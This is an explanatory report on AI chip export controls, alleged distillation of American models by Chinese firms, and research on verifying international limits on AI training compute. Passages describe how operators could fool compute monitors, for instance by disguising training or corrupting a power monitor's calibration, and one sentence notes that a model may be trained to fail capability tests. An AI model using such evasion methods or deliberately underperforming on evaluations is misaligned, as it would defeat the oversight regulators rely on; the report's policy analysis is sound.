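The Shanghai company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would help it run a finished model for many users, but would help less with training a large model, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training.

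The rule still applies after the chips have arrived. If the Finnish data centre bought its chips for local customers and took on the Shanghai company a year later, it would need a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving them. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is owned by an American company and the exporter files reports.

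Whether a chip needs a licence may now depend on who uses it, much as under a catch-all control. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, but a customer can hide behind a shell company. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows, are exempt. A customer could use the same chips to train a recommender one day and a language model the next, and the data centre might not be able to tell the difference without looking at the customer's program.

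### Whether algorithms, data and weights can go on a list

In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined how existing export controls apply to AI itself. Control lists usually cover software "specially designed" for a listed item and technical information "required" for the performance that puts the item on the list. Algorithms, training data and models could all count as software or technical information, but governments interpret these terms differently.

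Basic learning algorithms would seldom qualify, because developers use them for almost everything and have usually published them. Training data can be better evidence of its owner's purpose. A million raw photographs of the sea have many uses, but the likely purpose is clearer if someone has outlined every warship and labelled it by class. A model trained on the labelled pictures to guide a listed missile would probably need a licence, but a general model that can recognise warships among thousands of other things probably would not, even if a navy used it for the same job.

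Brockmann notes that many arms makers commission their own data sets, which makes the data's purpose easier to establish. He also warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt research and trade. Catch-all controls can cover an unlisted model if it is intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or for military users in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

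Even a clear list entry would be hard to enforce. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same as weights. At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and could be sent abroad in under seven hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Brockmann notes that officials would need specialised audits using digital forensics to prove that a company had sent such a file.

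Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the usual export-control exemption for public material applies, and nobody can recall the copies. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights later that month. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). An army can adapt such a model without asking its developer or any government.

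The army still needs hardware to run the model. A 3-terabyte model would need at least 22 H200s to fit in memory, and many more to serve thousands of users at once. Chip controls therefore still have some effect after a model is published, although almost any government could obtain 22 chips.

Brockmann suggests that governments should agree on which military uses of AI trigger a licence, such as use in fully autonomous weapons, and add narrow control-list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. Narrow entries would suit the existing legal tests but would do little about general-purpose models, the main concern of the American chip rules.

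### Distillation: a transfer that customs officers cannot see

A developer can acquire much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Only text crosses the border, and each answer looks like one an ordinary customer might receive. A billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, take up about 4 gigabytes. No export control list covers the solution to a maths problem, so the most obvious obstacle is the American companies' terms of use.

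On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of breaking those terms on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their strategy.

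The agencies accused DeepSeek of distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, or they may have been careless. The discrepancy in dates does not show that the accusation as a whole is false.

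China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

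The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but he also called legitimate distillation fair. The United States objects to secrecy and broken terms, which the commerce ministry's reply did not discuss.

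AI companies have to do most of the enforcement. The agencies advised them to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. As with drone inspections, false alarms are likely, and an honest customer might receive a worse answer without knowing why.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Analysts thought Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s that year. If all the smuggled chips were H100s, 140,000 of them would have a combined TPP of about 2.2 billion, almost as much as the 2.4 billion of the legal H20s. The range is so wide that smuggling could have been a minor source of China's computing power or one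 of the main ones.

Individual cases are hard to confirm too. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Servers of this type normally hold eight chips, so the deal would have involved about 256. Moonshot disputed the documents.

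Estimates of China's own output also disagree. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. These figures overstate China's independence, because some of Huawei's chips contained processors that TSMC had made for another customer. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to persuade foreign factories that their products need no licence.

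### The gap between American and Chinese models

The measured gap between US and Chinese AI models depends heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October.

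Two months later the gap looked much larger. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28 percent lower than the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis had made its index harder in late October, and Kimi's world ranking fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one. Two students who score 97 and 100 on an easy exam may be much further apart on a hard one, so the change of test could explain most of the apparent increase. Qi thinks the harder tests are more relevant because they include long programming and research tasks.

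Estimates in months also vary. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*), while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

None of these figures measures how large the gap would be without export controls. Controls may widen the gap while distillation narrows it, so the gap could be small even if the controls work.

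The companies' own plans are more direct evidence. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week of the November announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in a news agency report carried by The Business Times.

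This forecast comes from unnamed people, and Moonshot may find other chips or more efficient methods. Z.AI's flagship is already late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Z.AI has meanwhile released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models three or four times as large.

### Buying time or speeding up a rival

Supporters of the controls see delay as the aim, as with supercomputers, and Qi gives a reason why delay might matter more for AI. American laboratories increasingly use their best models to develop the next ones, so a laboratory with more computing power may extend its lead. If so, a year's delay could have lasting effects. The same delay matters much less if progress slows, or if armies need only models that anyone can already download.

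Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality. China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2014, so it would have sought independence anyway, but its AI companies preferred Nvidia's products. After the US government allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Lifting controls may therefore not win back the customers lost while they were in place.

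Much of this disagreement depends on access to chipmaking equipment. Extra demand helps Huawei only if its suppliers can make more and better chips, and the United States and its allies restrict the machines needed to make them. If those restrictions hold, Chinese companies may want domestic chips for years without getting enough of them. The American government seems unsure which argument to follow. It is willing to consider letting Chinese companies buy H200s, but it is making it harder for them to rent the same chips abroad.

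The controls also affect diplomacy. In July 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described the accusations against Moonshot as a threat to cooperation between the two countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in September, but in the same statement it offered "constructive and professional discussions" and noted that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

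A shortage of chips might give China a reason to bargain. But any agreement to limit computing power would need a reliable count of each side's chips. American companies have sales records for Nvidia's chips, while foreign governments have none for the chips Huawei makes and sells inside China. Counting China's chips therefore becomes harder as it relies more on Huawei's.

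## 2023 to 2026: proposals to verify how computing power is used

The same AI chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so counting a country's chips would not show how they are being used. Since 2023, researchers have therefore been working on ways to check the computing itself. Most of their proposals would ban or license only the largest training runs, measured in total operations. By late 2026, researchers had tested some of the proposed sensors on real chips, but no treaty required anyone to install them.

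### Logging a training run without revealing the model

Many later proposals build on the scheme of Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model of 2022. It works as follows:

1. Governments monitor the few factories that make advanced chips and record the owner of every chip by its serial number.
2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and calculates a digital fingerprint of that copy. The owner keeps the copy, and inspectors get only the fingerprint. The timing is random because a cheat who knew it could load a harmless model just beforehand.
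3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and several intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the fingerprints. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.

The two sides check a transcript on a small group of computers that both trust and that have no outside connection. The developer loads the transcript, and the computers repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results match. They can also add up the operations or test the finished model. The inspectors learn only whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run broke the rules, much as inspectors under New START could count covered warheads without seeing their design.

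Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, so they can leave most chips alone. The number they have to check is:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here p is the chance of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ operations at full speed. If each chip logs its memory once every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 314 chips will have a log from the past month. That makes q about 0.3 percent, so inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching the company. Catching a run ten times as large would take about 77 checks.

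Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA employed in 2021, could find a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. His estimate assumed 10 million chips. There are now about 20 million advanced AI chips, so on his other assumptions the job would take about 470 inspectors.

The bigger difficulties are technical. Other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the transcript check with fake records. Shavit also knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the security features that the logging needs.

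### Sensors outside the chip

A government that controls a data centre might also corrupt the logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six layers of verification, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat. The first is logging by the chips themselves. Two more use separate devices, with one layer recording the data that passes between chips and the other recording physical signs such as power use. The last three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

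Power use is the verification layer with the most test results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software could tell training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for types of model it had not seen. When they disguised the training in one way, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but a second test brought it back to at least 98 percent.

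That method needs examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor using only examples of permitted work. He recorded a single H200 chip while it was idle or running a finished model, and set the monitor to raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

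If each of 10,000 chips in a data centre had its own sensor, and the error rate stayed at one false alarm per sensor per working day, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

An operator could also sabotage the monitor while its alarm level is being set. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used for this made the monitor miss one disguised training run completely. Inspectors could not have found the problem by testing the monitor with undisguised training, which it still flagged. They would need to be sure what the chip was doing during those recordings.

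A single meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install and protect. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter could use this rhythm to detect at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. An operator could make the rhythm less regular by varying the amount of work in each step. The meter still detected at least 87 percent of these runs within a day, and in small experiments the irregular steps made training take roughly two to four times as much computing.

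These results come from simulated power readings, not from a working data centre. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other computing jobs with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

Work on the data sent between chips is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, which inspectors could then compare with the developer's declaration. The method does not cover chips that the developer never declared.

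### Finding the chips

Inspectors could check a chip's location from afar by measuring how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km, so it can't be in Shanghai. Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem farther away. The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in another machine, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

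Undeclared data centres are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment. The last column of the table assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Visible from outside | Operations in about ten months |
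|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10²⁴ |

Electricity records also do not reliably identify data centres. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and a 0.1-megawatt site would be hard to pick out among millions of medium-sized businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

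*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret buildings. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further investigation would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but if they were H100s, about 3 percent of them could together perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

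Whistleblowers could help fill the gap, and a programme to protect and reward them needs no new technology. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. With 20 people, it is only 18 percent. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a government can threaten everyone on a project at once. Baker and colleagues therefore rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear.

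### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on large training runs. In both nuclear and AI verification, inspectors have to deal with civilian companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and account for items that have peaceful uses. Governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all of them told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles. By his rough calculations, inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

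Verification is easier for AI than for nuclear technology in one respect, because a handful of companies make the best chips, while many countries mine or process uranium. But some of the most useful nuclear methods have no equivalent for AI. For example, inspectors can look for the particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind, but a training run leaves none. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a piece of software does. Governments agreed to nuclear inspections after seeing what the bombs could do, while some of the dangers of AI are still speculative.

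Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although their weaker predecessors did. Detecting secret plants remains the hardest part of verification. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear plants in four countries, and in three of them it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. The exception was Iraq, where it had special powers after the Gulf War. Inspectors of AI computing would probably depend on such tips too, and therefore on governments being willing to share them.

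History suggests that AI verification would take a long time to develop. The IAEA's inspectors started with research reactors, expanded over the following years to all of a country's declared plants, and gained real powers to look for undeclared ones only in the 1990s. Daley adds that scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. He thinks that pace would be too slow for AI and proposes short rounds of joint testing before negotiations begin.

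Baker recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and that governments set up a limited inspection system they can expand quickly after a crisis. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras in known data centres immediately if governments let them in. Security features built into chips would take longer to have an effect, because a feature added today protects only the chips made from now on.

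### Does computing power still track capability?

All these schemes assume that training a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computing. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

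Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The limits are 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. Under the last two, a developer could have trained these Claude models legally, but would have needed a licence for any run above 10²⁵.

In a forum post, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing, because unmonitored data centres might already be large enough for a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Even so, a company that stayed below 10²⁶ would not have been far behind.

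Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The estimate does not cover training, and some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of operations needed to train a model may not have fallen as fast.

Even if the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell only threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²⁵ after about two years to cover the same models. A violator could then train such a model with 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, and the building would no longer stand out on a satellite image. At 13-fold a year, the limit would have to drop that far in about 11 months.

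Daley also points out that some models give better answers when they do more computing on each question, so a developer can improve a model's results without another training run. He still defends limits on training as a temporary measure, since the largest runs need so many chips and so much power that they are fairly easy to notice. Computing power also remains valuable because a company with more chips can test more ideas and serve more users. Limiting the operations used in training is therefore a reasonable way to slow the biggest developers, but it does not reliably stop others from catching up.

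### Testing abilities instead

Governments could limit what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. For example, an agreement might require a developer to stop training once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Governments would then not have to lower a computing power threshold as training methods improved.

Such a limit needs tests that show what a model cannot do. This is difficult to show, because a model may fail at a task it is able to do if the examiner prompts it poorly or its developer trained it to fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, warns that the best models now score too high on existing tests for the results to show the limits of their abilities. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy has also concluded that such evaluations are not on track to fill the role that governments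 and companies expect of them.

Another option is to measure pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Companies would reveal much less by sharing a loss figure than by giving access to the model. Kaplan responded to the proposal by publishing Anthropic's figures, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

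Thorough evaluations require far more access, which exposes far more sensitive information. Anthropic let METR, a research group that tests AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. The United States and China would presumably be much more guarded with each other's inspectors than Anthropic was with the readers of a report it had invited.

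Companies could instead disclose how they divide their computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and publish the share of computing that went to making models more capable. In one example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that meant 6 percent of chips, a company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

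Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power. The company also promised to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. The evaluators' experience may show which measurements a company can share without revealing its methods, but a voluntary arrangement will provide little evidence about how to catch a government that wants to cheat.

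Evaluations also can't entirely replace chip monitoring, since inspectors can test only the models they know about. Baker and colleagues stress that even perfect tests would not reveal a model in a hidden data centre.

### What a training log misses about weapons

Compute monitoring is least useful for the weapons that armies are using now. If a program that recognises vehicles from a drone takes 10²⁰ operations to train, one H100 could train it in about three days. The strictest of the proposals would monitor only training runs of at least 10²² operations, 100 times as many. Shavit acknowledges that people could train vision models for drones on a few consumer graphics cards, and that monitoring everyone's home computer would be unacceptable.

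Large models present a different problem because they can be adapted for military use after the recorded training ends. A transcript might show that a developer trained a general model on ordinary text and pictures, within every limit. An army could later copy the model, train it a little further on images of tanks and install a smaller version in a drone. The original transcript would still be accurate, but it would not cover the further training or the drone.

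Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI verification with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted look-alike by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can similarly measure what an AI system will do in battle. Researchers are trying to understand how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

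### Large buildings with many uses

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about controlling military AI applies less to a cap on very large training runs. Inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for civilian or military use, and they would have few data centres to monitor. One estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount.

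The trade-off between transparency and security would still apply. Daley warns that even brief summaries of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, and that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better tools. The weakening link between computing and capability is at least as serious a problem, because it pushes the limit down towards amounts of computing that fit in buildings nobody can identify.

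Daley suggests a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could train whatever they liked. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. This suits two countries that both fear surprises, but it would not appeal to a country that expected a small lead to become permanent.

A warning also has to arrive in time to stop the run. Shavit's inspections aim to find a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end, by which time the developer could have copied the finished model to any number of hard drives. Inspectors could find it earlier if they used a lower limit and checked chips during the run. If power meters work as well in real data centres as in simulations, they could usually detect a forbidden run within a day of its start, when inspectors could still demand that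 the operator stop.
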